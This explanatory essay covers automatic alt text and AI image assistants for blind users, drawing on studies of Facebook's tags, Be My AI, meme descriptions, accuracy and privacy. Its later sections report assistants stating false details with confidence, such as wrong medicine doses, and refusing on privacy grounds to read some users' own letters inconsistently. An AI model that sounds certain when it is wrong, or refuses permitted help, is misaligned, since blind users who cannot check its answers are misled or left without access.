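Accurate alt text can mislead people by mentioning something ordinary. Stangl, Morris and Gurari (2020), in *Person, Shoes, Tree. Is the Person Naked?*, quote a 39-year-old art teacher who said that Facebook sometimes told her only "person, shoes, and trees". She asked whether the person was naked, or perhaps standing on top of a tree in nothing but shoes. Microsoft Research's *Alt text that informs* (2020) calls the remark tongue-in-cheek, but it makes sense because most people in photos wear shoes, and a friend would mention them only if there were something unusual about them.

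Alt text therefore needs to be more than accurate. Muehlbradt and Kane explain that the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, the main international standard for accessible websites, require alt text to serve essentially the same purpose as the image. "Ten people, car" is accurate but fails that test. Adding "Image may contain" wouldn't help, because it only expresses doubt about whether the people and the car are in the image.

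Researchers knew about this problem long before AAT. In 2005 Petrie and colleagues interviewed five blind people, who thought the most useful information depended on the context. According to Stangl and colleagues, Petrie's team recommended that descriptions cover an image's purpose, objects and people, activities, location, colours and emotion. AAT's first vocabulary was mostly about objects, people and scenes, and could not express an image's purpose.

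### Common details and important ones

Facebook chose AAT's concepts by how often they appeared across its users' photos. This works badly for anyone whose photos are all alike. In *Awesome Text Post* (2018), a discussion on the forum MetaFilter, someone who ran an environmental charity's Facebook page complained that AAT produced descriptions like "people, outdoors", which applied to almost all of the charity's photos.

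If 95 of the charity's last 100 photos show people outdoors, a follower who hears "people, outdoors" can rule out only five of them. A tag such as "otter" that applied to a single photo would rule out 99. But a rare detail isn't necessarily important. A traffic cone might also appear in only one photo, and the follower would learn nothing useful from hearing about it. To choose between the otter and the cone, the software would need information about why the charity had posted the picture.

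News photos have the same problem. One of Stangl's participants pointed out that a photographer may take 1,500 pictures of a protest, but only two appear on the website. "Why did those two pictures get chosen?" she asked. She couldn't learn that from tags such as "crowd" and "street", which would fit nearly all 1,500 pictures.

Newer software can still favour what is typical. Seppala (2026) argues in *Alt Text Ekphrasis and the Placeholder Nature in the Interpretation of Art* that automatic alt text emphasises whatever a model's training data made prominent, even if it has little to do with an artwork's core meaning. The description then works as a placeholder, from which the listener learns that there is an image and roughly what it shows.

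### What goes missing, and why

**The significance of an event or person.** In the article kestrell reposted, Fleet gives the example of a photo of a Black Lives Matter protest that automatic alt text might describe as "people street demonstration". She said this "just does not suffice in moments of importance". The description mentions the demonstration but not its cause, which a listener would need to know to understand why anyone shared the photo.

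The photo of Kennedy's car is a harder case. Recognising Kennedy would help, but he rode in many motorcades, and this photo is famous because he was shot moments later. The image doesn't show that, so the software would have to recognise this particular photograph or find the information in the surrounding text.

At its launch, AAT could detect that an image contained text but could not read the text out. One of Stangl's participants wanted to know what was written on a protest sign behind a speaker at a podium. The description "person, sign" would be accurate whether the sign supported or denounced the speaker.

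Symbols can cause similar confusion. Another participant asked his interviewer to describe a picture of a computer adapter and learned that the "lightning bolt" was an actual picture of a lightning bolt on the device. He said he definitely wanted that detail.

Memes often combine a picture, words and knowledge that the audience already has. Bhansali and colleagues give an example with three pictures of the actress Anna Kendrick. The text on the first is "A candle maker is called a 'chandler'", and the text on the second is "I found that out on Bing". In the third she is laughing. The joke is that "chandler" and "Bing" together make Chandler Bing, the name of a character in the television series *Friends*.

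A description such as "one person, smiling, text" would leave out all of this. Reading the words aloud would help, but a listener who didn't connect them with *Friends* would hear a fact about candles and then a remark about a search engine.

People who post memes rarely add alt text themselves. Stine, interviewed by Time magazine, couldn't recall ever finding any on a meme. Aser Tolentino, who coordinates accessible technology at the Society for the Blind in northern California, told the magazine that the online community also loses out because blind people can't take part.

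Fortune (2016) gave the example of someone posting "Sunday night splurge!" with a photo of a pizza. A blind friend who hears the caption and the tag "pizza" has nearly everything they need to understand the post. AAT works best in cases like this, where the caption explains why the photo was posted and the tag only has to name the food.

The connection between a photo and the text posted with it is often less obvious. One of Stangl's participants said he had to use people's "strange texts" to infer why they had shared personal photos. Another said that if a friend was showing off an engagement ring, hearing only "ring" wouldn't be enough, and she would want to know whether it was a princess cut. The cut wouldn't matter in a photo of the same friend at a barbecue. Software that doesn't use the text of the post can't determine which photo is about the ring.

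The American Foundation for the Blind, quoted by Internet Scout, advises people to show some personality when they describe photos on social media. It points out that you probably shared the picture of your dog because of his "hilarious quizzical expression", not because he is "a black-and-white pitbull mix". Software can identify the dog's colour much more easily than his expression, but listeners can't tell from the colour why the picture is funny.

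AAT's tag "smiling" also covers different expressions. One of Stangl's participants wanted to know whether people on Facebook were smiling or smirking, and whether it was "a mischievous look". Participants wanted details like these partly to decide how to respond to the photo, and a friendly comment that suits a smile may not suit a smirk.

### What people wanted in different settings

Stangl's team interviewed 28 blind and low-vision people in the United States, aged 18 to 67, for 75 minutes to two hours each. Some had been blind from birth and others had lost their sight as adults. The researchers asked them to open several websites, apps or documents on their phones, look for images and say what they would want to know about them. The interviews covered seven settings.

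| Where the image appears | What participants wanted to know | Example |
|---|---|---|
| News | Why the image was there, who was in it, what was happening and where | Whether people on a bus were smiling or in tears |
| Social networks | Who was in the photo, their expressions and what they were doing | Five family members in front of a Christmas tree |
| Online shops | Colour, shape, material, fit, and any text or logos | How a mug's handle was attached |
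| Employers' websites | Expressions, clothes, diversity and the workplace | Whether the board was "a bunch of white guys" |
| Dating sites | Hair, build, clothes, tattoos and setting | Whether all the photos were selfies |
| Office documents | Whether the image mattered, and details relevant to the topic | The atoms and bonds in a molecule |
| Digital books and PDFs | Much the same as in office documents | Diagrams, charts and maps |

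A blind user might need different descriptions of the same photo of a woman in a jacket. On a shopping site they would want to know about the zip and sleeves, on an employer's site whether she looked unhappy, and in a news story who she was. Of the details that users wanted about scenes and people, only the people present and any text applied in all seven settings, according to Microsoft Research's summary.

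Participants' experiences with image descriptions were generally poor, except on Facebook, the only social network where they reported engaging with descriptions. One called its app "honestly pretty accessible" because it told her people's names and something about the setting. Facebook has since stopped using face recognition to name people. None of the descriptions participants found in news articles told them what they needed to know. The art teacher once tried to buy an ottoman on Amazon and had to search customers' comments to find out what it looked like.

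The study shows the range of what people wanted but not how many wanted each thing, because the researchers deliberately didn't count. The evidence is also weaker for dating sites and digital books. None of the participants had visited a dating site, so they were guessing what they would want there. Digital books always came last in the interview, and the researchers suspect that people gave short answers because they were tired.

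Knowing the setting isn't enough to decide what to describe either. A person might look at the same shop photo to choose a present, or to check that the right item arrived and that its scratch was already there. Stangl and colleagues left people's reasons for looking at an image out of their 2020 analysis. Bhansali and colleagues cite a 2021 follow-up by Stangl's team, among other studies, to support the need for flexible descriptions that suit the context.

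### Choosing a photo to post

Some of Stangl's participants also wanted descriptions of photos they had taken themselves. They already knew what they wanted the picture to show, but not whether the camera had captured it.

This may be why the people in Zhao's study still asked a sighted person before posting, even with automatic descriptions of their albums. Muehlbradt and Kane cite research in which people sharing photos wanted to know the quality of each picture and when and where they had taken it. Phones usually record the time and place, but quality is partly a matter of judgement.

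An omission can also do more harm to a blind user who posts a photo than to one who scrolls past it. Earlier research cited by Stangl and colleagues found that blind people use descriptions to avoid sharing photos that are unprofessional, poor in quality or inappropriate. An accurate description of a birthday cake may leave out the underwear drying behind it, and the poster may learn of it only from the comments.

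Muehlbradt and Kane point out that a blind person may not know how complete a description is, and a sighted person may not know which missing details the blind person needs. They therefore asked six blind people to work with a sighted friend, spouse or roommate to write captions for photos of people, places and events. Choosing a photo to post also requires both people's knowledge, because the blind poster knows what the picture should convey and a sighted friend can tell whether it does.

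### The case for saying less

Adding interpretation to a description can make it much worse. In Flickr Foundation's *When Past Meets Predictive*, exhibition curators recall how a caption generator described Al Chang's photograph of troops comforting a grieving fellow American soldier in Korea. The caption began "Enjoying a peaceful afternoon with my best buddy" and included dog hashtags, although there was no dog in the photo.

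"Two people, outdoor" would have left out the grief, but it wouldn't have suggested a pleasant afternoon instead. When the curators gave captions in this style to an image generator, it produced dreamy, overly positive pictures that lacked the "bite" of the originals. A listener who trusted the captions might imagine similar scenes.

Some people would also rather have the facts and draw their own conclusions. When Stangl's team asked about dating sites, one man said, "I don't want a third party telling me they think someone is handsome". Another participant suggested sticking to things "that are not a judgement". But participants were more willing to ask someone they knew for a subjective opinion. They seem to have objected mainly to opinions from strangers whose taste they couldn't assess, and opinions generated by software raise a similar problem.

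These are good arguments against software guessing at moods, but much weaker as a defence of "Ten people, car". Kennedy's name, the place and the date are facts, and a listener who knew them could supply the emotion. The same is true of the words on a protest sign. Even for the soldier in Korea, a description could include the fact that one soldier was holding another and leave the listener to work out why.

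A tag list also involves interpretation, because someone has to decide which facts to include, and listeners can draw conclusions only from those facts. A few relevant tags, such as "pizza" for a photo captioned "Sunday night splurge!", may be better than a paragraph, but irrelevant tags can lead people to the wrong conclusion.

### Which omissions newer models repair

Newer models are much better at reading words and explaining well-known jokes. Bhansali and colleagues asked four of them to describe 100 memes, including the text, the important visual details and the point of the joke. Two people then judged each description.

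| Model | Text accurate | Key visual details correct | Clarity of the joke (out of 5) | Contained unsupported or irrelevant claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 99% | 95% | 4.43 | 4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98% | 93% | 4.51 | 5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97% | 91% | 4.20 | 7% |
| Gemma 4 | 94% | 82% | 3.68 | 12% |

This is much better than "Image may contain text". But the models had advantages that ordinary alt text software may lack. The researchers instructed them to explain the meme's intent, and excluded hateful, abusive and politically sensitive memes.

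The researchers then tested descriptions by Gemini 3 Pro with 14 blind people. Each person heard six memes, two in each of three formats: a plain description, a conversation between two commentators, and a conversation between a commentator and a character from the meme. Participants explained the meme correctly 26 times out of 28 after the plain description, 25 after the two commentators, and 23 after the commentator and character. With so few answers, these differences could easily be due to chance.

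Participants understood the plain descriptions but enjoyed them less than the versions with two commentators. The plain description of the Anna Kendrick meme is about 150 words long, or half a minute at 300 words a minute, and ends by explaining the pun. In the commentators' version, one reads out the text and the other suddenly makes the connection and says, "Wait Chandler Bing." Participants found the commentators' versions more immersive and were keener to hear more memes in that format. One complained that the plain description "tells me everything, so there's nothing left to figure out".

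Automatic alt text (AAT) left out information people needed to get a joke. The newer descriptions can include all of it but still spoil the joke, a problem the commentators partly solved by delaying the explanation. Participants tended to replay the commentators for enjoyment and the plain descriptions for clarification.

Descriptions of mood remain unreliable. MemeBuddy's three versions of the Kendrick meme differ on her expression in the middle picture. It is a "mischievous, excited smile" in the plain description, a "cheesy, awkward grin" in the commentators' version, and "hilariously forced" in the character's version. A listener would imagine a different joke-teller from each, and all three are worded with equal confidence.

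Models can also make everything sound nice. Fleet told the digital rights group EFF that blind people were posting AI-generated descriptions of their personal photos "in droves", and that the language had a "hyper-normative quality". She said the descriptions called any scene with a child or a dog heartwarming, any sunset vibrant, and a couch and a lamp calm or cozy, and often left out oddities and unflattering details. She compared the result to "Ikea pressboard". Fleet was giving her impression and had no count of such descriptions, but if she is right, the newer descriptions add a mood that may not match the photo.

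The meme study largely didn't test how a picture relates to its post. Participants heard each meme on its own, and the researchers chose memes that needed only common background knowledge. On a real feed, someone might post the Kendrick meme because a friend called Chandler has just started making candles. MemeBuddy would explain the reference to *Friends* but miss the reason for the post. Bhansali and colleagues also warn that the system doesn't check cultural references against any outside source, so it may get obscure memes wrong.

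Droutsas, Spyridonis and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging human insight and automation*, find that automatic alt text still has limited value for accessibility, and propose improving it with contextual information selected by people. This could work well for a museum or a newspaper, whose staff know why they chose an image. On social media, it would again depend on users, most of whom don't write anything.

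A current model would probably recognise the photograph of Kennedy's car because people have written so much about it, but nobody has written about most family photos. A picture of four people in a garden may matter to the whole family because it was the last one of their grandfather, who died the next day. A model could describe the roses, the teapot and his straw hat accurately, but it could not explain why the picture matters unless someone supplied that information.

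## Assistants that describe images and answer questions

An image assistant is an app or device feature that describes an image on request and answers follow-up questions. This lets the listener choose some of the details, which someone writing a description in advance would have to guess. For example, a listener who knows why a picture of a grandfather in a garden matters can ask whether he was smiling or who was sitting next to him.

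### Early ways to ask for more

*Rich Representations of Visual Content for Screen Reader Users* (Morris, Johnson and colleagues, 2018) proposed alternatives to standard alt text, which had hardly changed since 1995. Screen readers still read the same fixed text to everyone. The researchers built six prototypes on an Android tablet.

The progressive detail prototype split a description into levels. For a photo of a family in Wild West costumes, the first level mentioned the man, woman and baby, the second described their hats and clothes, and the third described the old-fashioned saloon around them. In the spatial prototype, users moved a finger across the picture and heard a label for each region they touched. The multimedia prototype added music or sound effects. Another prototype offered set categories of information, such as setting and emotion, and another described well-known landmarks.

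The sixth prototype let listeners type or speak a question, which it stored with the photo. The poster, a friend or a paid worker could answer later, and the next listener would hear both the question and the answer. Today's assistants answer within seconds, but generally only the person who asked hears the answer, so two blind friends who want the same detail about a photo each have to ask for it.

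Fourteen legally blind adults tried the progressive, spatial and multimedia prototypes. The researchers left out the question-and-answer prototype to keep the sessions short. Eleven participants ranked the progressive prototype first, and most ranked ordinary alt text below both the progressive and spatial prototypes. The study measured participants' preferences and their confidence that they understood the images, but not whether they understood them correctly.

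Users of the spatial prototype could miss parts of an image without knowing it, a problem that also affects question answering. One woman exploring a picture of Mount Rushmore touched only two of the four presidents' faces. She still guessed what the picture was, but in a family photo she could have missed two relatives. Another participant disliked "not knowing how many things are tagged". Four people suggested adding a short overview of the whole image.

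Facebook's 2021 rebuild gave a short description by default and more detail in an optional panel. According to Facebook, the panel counted the things in a photo, including some the default description had left out. It gave their positions as top, middle or bottom, or as left, center or right, and ranked them by prominence. For the charity run photo, it might have listed two people in the center as primary and a tree on the right as secondary. But a listener couldn't ask what was written on the medals, and the medals could appear in the panel only if Facebook's vocabulary included them.

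### Apps, screen readers and glasses

Microsoft launched Seeing AI on the iPhone in 2017 and on Android in December 2023, according to SmarterArticles' *When Help Makes Things Up* (2026). The Android version let people ask questions about a scanned document, such as what the total on a receipt was.

Be My Eyes, a Danish company that connects blind people with sighted volunteers by video, added Be My AI in 2023. The tool used OpenAI's GPT-4 to describe photos and answer questions about them. SmarterArticles reports that by March 2026 the service had more than a million blind and low-vision users and about ten times as many volunteers. A user who doubts the software's answer can still call a volunteer.

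Screen readers have gained similar features, so people don't have to switch to another app. Google added descriptions from its Gemini model to TalkBack in 2024, and in May 2025 it announced that users could also ask questions about an image or the whole screen. JAWS began offering descriptions from ChatGPT and Claude in 2024, and NVDA users can install add-ons that do much the same.

Smart glasses save people from having to hold up a phone. *Blind Egyptian entrepreneur's AI app helps others 'see' the world* (Rizk, Fahmy and Ezz, 2026) describes ScribeMe, an app for phones and Meta's glasses that has thousands of users in 140 countries. Karen Morad, a 16-year-old from Cairo who went blind five years ago, used it on safari in Kenya, where it gave her a running commentary on the animals, how far away they were and what they were doing. "I could truly see," she said. Her brother developed the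 app, so she isn't an independent reviewer. But a running commentary does have an advantage over answers to questions, because it can include an animal she had no reason to ask about.

In a 2025 survey by the American Foundation for the Blind, 44% of disabled participants had used AI for visual descriptions, compared with 26% of nondisabled participants, according to the foundation's *The AI Quagmire* (2026). Hanuschock and Silverman (2026), in *Innovation for Access*, analysed the same survey and found that, of 290 blind and low-vision people who used these descriptions, 51% did so at least once a day. Reading text was the most common use, at 93%, and 78% had used AI to describe photos that they or others had taken.

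### One photo and one question

Suppose a blind friend of the two sisters comes across their charity run photo on Facebook. She hears that it may be an image of two people, smiling, and a tree, and she wants to know more. An exchange with an assistant might go like this:

1. She opens her phone's share menu and sends the photo to the assistant. This usually sends the picture without its caption or comments, whereas a screenshot of the whole post would include any that were on the screen.
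2. She hears a paragraph about two smiling women in running clothes with medals around their necks, and a man beside them with his back to the camera.
3. She asks what is written on the medals. The answer is "10K Finisher".
4. She compares the answer with the post. The caption mentions a charity run, so the answer seems right.

She now knows from the paragraph that the sisters ran a race, the most important fact missing from the tag list. Her question adds a detail few descriptions would include. But her check is weak, because the caption would fit a 5K just as well. To be sure of the distance, she would need to find a comment that mentions it or ask one of the sisters.

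When Be My AI can't read a label, a blind user can turn the package around and try again, but she can't retake a friend's photo if a ribbon covers part of a medal. However, a sighted person has usually framed the friend's photo, which avoids many of the problems blind people have with pointing a camera.

### What a question can repair

| What the tag list left out | What the paragraph mentions | What a question can add |
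|---|---|---|
| The race | Running clothes and medals | The words on the medals, if they are legible |
| The sisters' father | A man with his back to the camera | His clothes and posture, but not who he is |
| The dog behind his legs | Nothing | Perhaps the dog, but she has no reason to ask about it |
| Why the sisters entered | Nothing | Nothing, unless their shirts name the charity |

Asking questions works best when the first description hints at what to ask about. *Say It My Way* (Zamiri Zeraati, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studied 11 blind people who used Be My AI in their daily lives. One woman learned from the app that there were several decorative pillows on a sofa, so she asked what colour they were. Participants asked for more description after hearing the first one in about 40% of their diary entries.

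The sisters' friend could ask whether there is anything else in the photo. This might reveal the dog, but she would never know when she had heard about everything in it. Models can also become less reliable as conversations grow longer and people request more details, according to research cited in *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*.

A long first description can help by mentioning things users wouldn't think to ask about. One participant in the study by Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues photographed the view from her aeroplane window and learned that another plane was parked next to hers. She thanked the app for "all the details".

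A list of the image's contents could give people similar hints in much less time. Another participant tried to read a large restaurant menu, but the app repeatedly left out whole sections. She suggested that it first list the sections, such as appetizers and desserts, and then let her choose which to hear.

Some omissions are deliberate. A lawyer in the study started asking for details piece by piece after the app left out parts of an image as "inappropriate". He wanted everything visible described as neutrally as possible. Users who don't suspect an omission have no reason to ask for details this way.

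### Long answers to short questions

*AI can describe a picture, but it still struggles to understand* (Mirchandani, October 2026) reports on a University of Maryland study in which Be My AI often gave blind users long answers instead of the specific information they needed. *Say It My Way*, from the same university, documents this problem in detail.

Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues first had each participant try five tasks in the lab, such as finding an exit door or a particular box of soup. The participants then used Be My AI for ten days and discussed the results in an interview. Together they produced 418 exchanges, 363 of them in daily life.

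In the median daily exchange, the person's messages totaled 10 words and the app's 160. At 300 words a minute, those 160 words take 32 seconds to hear.

Be My AI didn't accept a question with the first photo and always began with a general description, even if the user wanted only one fact. More than half of the participants considered this a critical limitation. A woman looking for her keys in an unfamiliar room said she had a question in mind before she took the picture. Another was searching for her TV remote and would have been happy to hear only that it wasn't in the photo, so she could quickly take the next one.

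The researchers taught participants several ways to steer the app, such as asking for less detail or explaining their goal. One woman repeatedly began her requests with "Tell me only about". Another participant found that after he stated his goal once, the app could apply it to his next photos in the same conversation. But most people usually just asked a question, which felt more natural. The app did not keep their preferences after the conversation ended. The lawyer suggested a "hurry button" for moments such as checking his clothes for stains before going out.

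Earlier users had similar complaints. *Emerging Practices for Large Multimodal Model (LMM) Assistance*, a 2024 study of Be My AI, found that the app often described images broadly instead of focusing on what the user was trying to do. One person adjusting a dial on an appliance had to ask what the arrow was pointing at.

When the first description is very short, users have to ask for more detail. The app in *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* started with a single sentence, partly because the researchers wanted to see what people would ask. Participants asked follow-up questions in 68% of their diary entries. One wrote that it "feels like pulling teeth to get all of the information!" and preferred apps that told her more without prompting. Some people avoided asking questions in public because they didn't want to speak to their phones there.

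Although Be My AI gave long answers, users judged 286 of their 363 daily exchanges with it (79%) to be short and successful. Another 53 were fairly short and unsuccessful, and 24 were long, with mixed results. These judgements may overstate success, since some users accepted wrong readings of microwave panels and washing machine knobs because they had no easy way to check them.

The study was small, and it probably encouraged more conversation than usual because the researchers asked each participant to submit at least 25 exchanges and to experiment with ways of guiding the app. Participants were also rarely in a hurry, so the study provides less evidence about when a long answer is most annoying.

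### How often the answers are wrong

The study of the one-sentence app gives a better idea of accuracy, because the researchers checked the answers against the photos. They found 549 questions that could be answered from the photos. The app, which used GPT-4o, answered 56.6% of these correctly and another 6.4% correctly but incompletely. When the app gave an answer, it included something false about 26% of the time.

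The first descriptions were much better. The researchers found that 91.8% of them described only what was in the photo. They suggest that training on people's ratings may encourage models to give answers that sound helpful instead of admitting doubt.

A simpler reason for the difference is probably also that the questions are harder. In a one-sentence description, the model can mention whatever is easiest to recognise and leave out a blurry label without saying anything false, but a user who asks the model to read that label has chosen one of the hardest details in the photo. The difficulty of the questions may therefore explain as much of the gap as the model's behaviour in conversation does.

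Accuracy varied a lot with the type of question. The app correctly answered 77.1% of questions about visual features such as colour, and 68.3% of those asking it to confirm something. Text was the most common subject, and 34.6% of the answers to the 156 questions about it contained false information. This is worrying because blind people use these tools mainly to read text.

Many mistakes were hard to notice. The app gave wrong cooking times and confused medicine doses such as 100 mg and 200 mg. It also described built-in braille markings to a man setting up a printer that had none. When another participant asked whether some cheese had blue mould, the app answered that none was visible, but a friend nearby could see it.

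The researchers collected this data in late 2024, and newer models are better at reading, as Bhansali's team showed in tests on memes. But memes usually have large, clear lettering, which is much easier to read than the small print on a curved bottle. The diary study cites earlier research in which Seeing AI and another reading device correctly read every word in printed material such as magazines, but only 13% of the words on curved surfaces such as pill bottles.

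People were still much happier with the GPT-4o app than with an older captioning system the same team had tested. Average satisfaction was 4.13 out of 5, compared with 2.76. The team also reports that accuracy rose from 1.95 to 2.9 out of 3, but the two studies scored it differently. A perfect score in the earlier study meant a description matched how a person would describe the scene, while in the later study it meant only that the description contained nothing invented. Accuracy probably did improve, but we can't tell from these scores by how much.

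### How blind users check answers

Blind users check what they hear in several ways, depending on what they asked and what a mistake would cost:

- If the app gives the location of an object, they can walk over and touch it. One woman used her cane to find out whether the app had correctly located an exit, and called the process "a tag team effort".
- They can compare an answer with what they already know. When Be My AI gave the expiration date on a bag of salad as February 2024, the user knew the salad couldn't be that old.
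- They can repeat the question or try another app. One woman asked about dark colours several times to see whether the answer stayed the same.
- For medication labels and medical reports, many preferred to ask a sighted person.

These examples come from Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues. The first method is the most reliable, but it doesn't work for a photo in a feed. The sisters' friend can't touch their medals, and she may know only what the post says about the race.

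Repeating a question is also a limited test, because the model may misread the same blurry number every time. Suggesting the right answer can be worse. When Be My AI gave the price of a dog bed as $699.90, one man asked whether it was actually $69.99. The app corrected the price, but the researchers couldn't tell whether it had processed the image again or just repeated his number. Asking it to read the price again, without suggesting a number, would have been a better test.

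Users can also discover an AI system's error too late. The sciencenews.dk article *When AI sounds certain, blind users have to trust it* describes a person who picks the box an AI system indicates and learns only later that the system was wrong. The article reports on a study by researchers in Copenhagen and Edinburgh of how AI can mislead people with visual impairments.

People may check an app's answers less as they gain experience with it. One participant in *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* gradually stopped checking because the answers had repeatedly been right. This is reasonable for choosing a shirt. But accuracy on colours and furniture is weak evidence that the app reads medication doses correctly, and a rare mistake there could be serious.

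The American Foundation for the Blind found another sign that people may miss errors. According to Hanuschock and Silverman, 59% of disabled users considered AI image descriptions "mostly accurate", compared with 52% of nondisabled users. The pattern reversed for automatic captions of speech, which 50% of disabled users and 59% of nondisabled users rated mostly accurate. SmarterArticles reports that the foundation concluded that disabled people detect errors more easily in captions than in visual descriptions. This is plausible, but more than a third of the disabled people who used visual descriptions were sighted. The groups may also have used different apps for different tasks.

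### When mistakes cause harm

Hanuschock and Silverman report that a user asked an AI tool for the directions on a tube of skin medication and was told to "chew 4 tablets 2 times per day". The user recognised the mistake because there were no tablets, and decided to confirm such answers with a person in future. The mistake would have been much harder to notice if the tool had said to apply the cream four times a day instead of twice.

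Another participant used AI to help read and complete tax forms that didn't work with a screen reader. A person who checked the information found errors that would have caused serious filing mistakes.

Of the blind and low-vision people who used AI descriptions, 61 (21%) said that a mistake had hurt them, compared with 9% of sighted users, both disabled and nondisabled. To explain the difference, Hanuschock and Silverman suggest that blind people can't check the answers by looking and may use the tools for more important tasks. More frequent use could also explain much of the difference, since about half of the blind and low-vision users relied on AI descriptions daily, compared with 9% of sighted users.

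The 21% is the share of people who remembered a harmful mistake, not the chance that any one answer will do harm. If everyone in the group had used the tool once a day for a year, with the same independent risk each time, a risk of about one in 1,500 per use would be enough for 21% of them to experience at least one harmful mistake. The true risk could be higher, because people can report only the mistakes they discover.

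### What people gain

Some people find even an unreliable answer valuable. A man on a plane couldn't identify the buttons above his seat by touch, so he asked the app what order they were in. The answer was wrong, but it helped him begin to make sense of the panel, and he thought this kind of access "could be really life-changing". A Paralympic athlete in the same diary study used the app at the gym to check that her guide dog was still safely nearby while she ran on a treadmill.

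Assistants can also help blind people check how they look in photos. A woman in the study by Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues told Be My AI that she was the person in a striped dress holding a white cane, then asked about her boots and earrings to make sure she looked good. The people in Zhao's study still relied on a sighted person before posting photos. With an assistant, they could have asked about the particular things that worried them.

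*How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* describes a potter who used the app to find out how his work might look to a sighted person. He asked about details such as the size of a mug's handle compared with its body. He could already feel the mug's shape, so the app added to what he knew, and he could judge some of its answers by touch.

In a 2024 study that SmarterArticles summarises, Adnin and Das interviewed 19 blind people, who valued Be My AI because it usually described images more thoroughly than sighted people did. But the athlete with the guide dog objected to phrases such as "warm setting" because she didn't think an app "should tell me how I should feel".

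### Privacy and refusals

An assistant can read someone a bank statement or medical letter that they might otherwise have to show a neighbour, but it may send the document to a technology company. Hanuschock and Silverman report that 60% of users would prefer AI to a human reader for sensitive information if the tool didn't save or share the images. If it shared them with a technology company, only 17% of disabled users and 28% of nondisabled users would prefer the AI.

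These answers contradict the common assumption that disabled people will readily give up privacy for access. They also suggest that many people would welcome tools that process images on the device. Apple's VoiceOver already does this, though a model small enough to run on a phone may give less detailed answers than one on a company's servers.

In February 2026 Be My Eyes announced that it would give Meta anonymized video data to help train AI models, according to the newsletter Top Tech Tidbits. The company promised strict privacy protections and let users opt out. Better training data could make assistants more accurate for blind people, whose photos and videos often differ from those of sighted people. But the survey suggests that many users would want to know about the data sharing before they show an assistant their mail.

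Some assistants refuse to answer in order to protect privacy, which can keep users from getting their own information. In *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, the app read out one man's letter, including details of his salary, but refused to read similar information for another participant. One person got past a refusal by accident when he misspelled a request to describe a man. Such inconsistent refusals don't protect people reliably, and they leave blind users unsure whether they can read their own mail.

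Photos from a feed raise a different problem, because the people in them haven't chosen to use the assistant. When the sisters' friend gives the assistant their picture, another company may receive an image they meant only for their Facebook friends. She could ask their permission first, but she could then also ask them what the medals say, and she wouldn't need the assistant for that.
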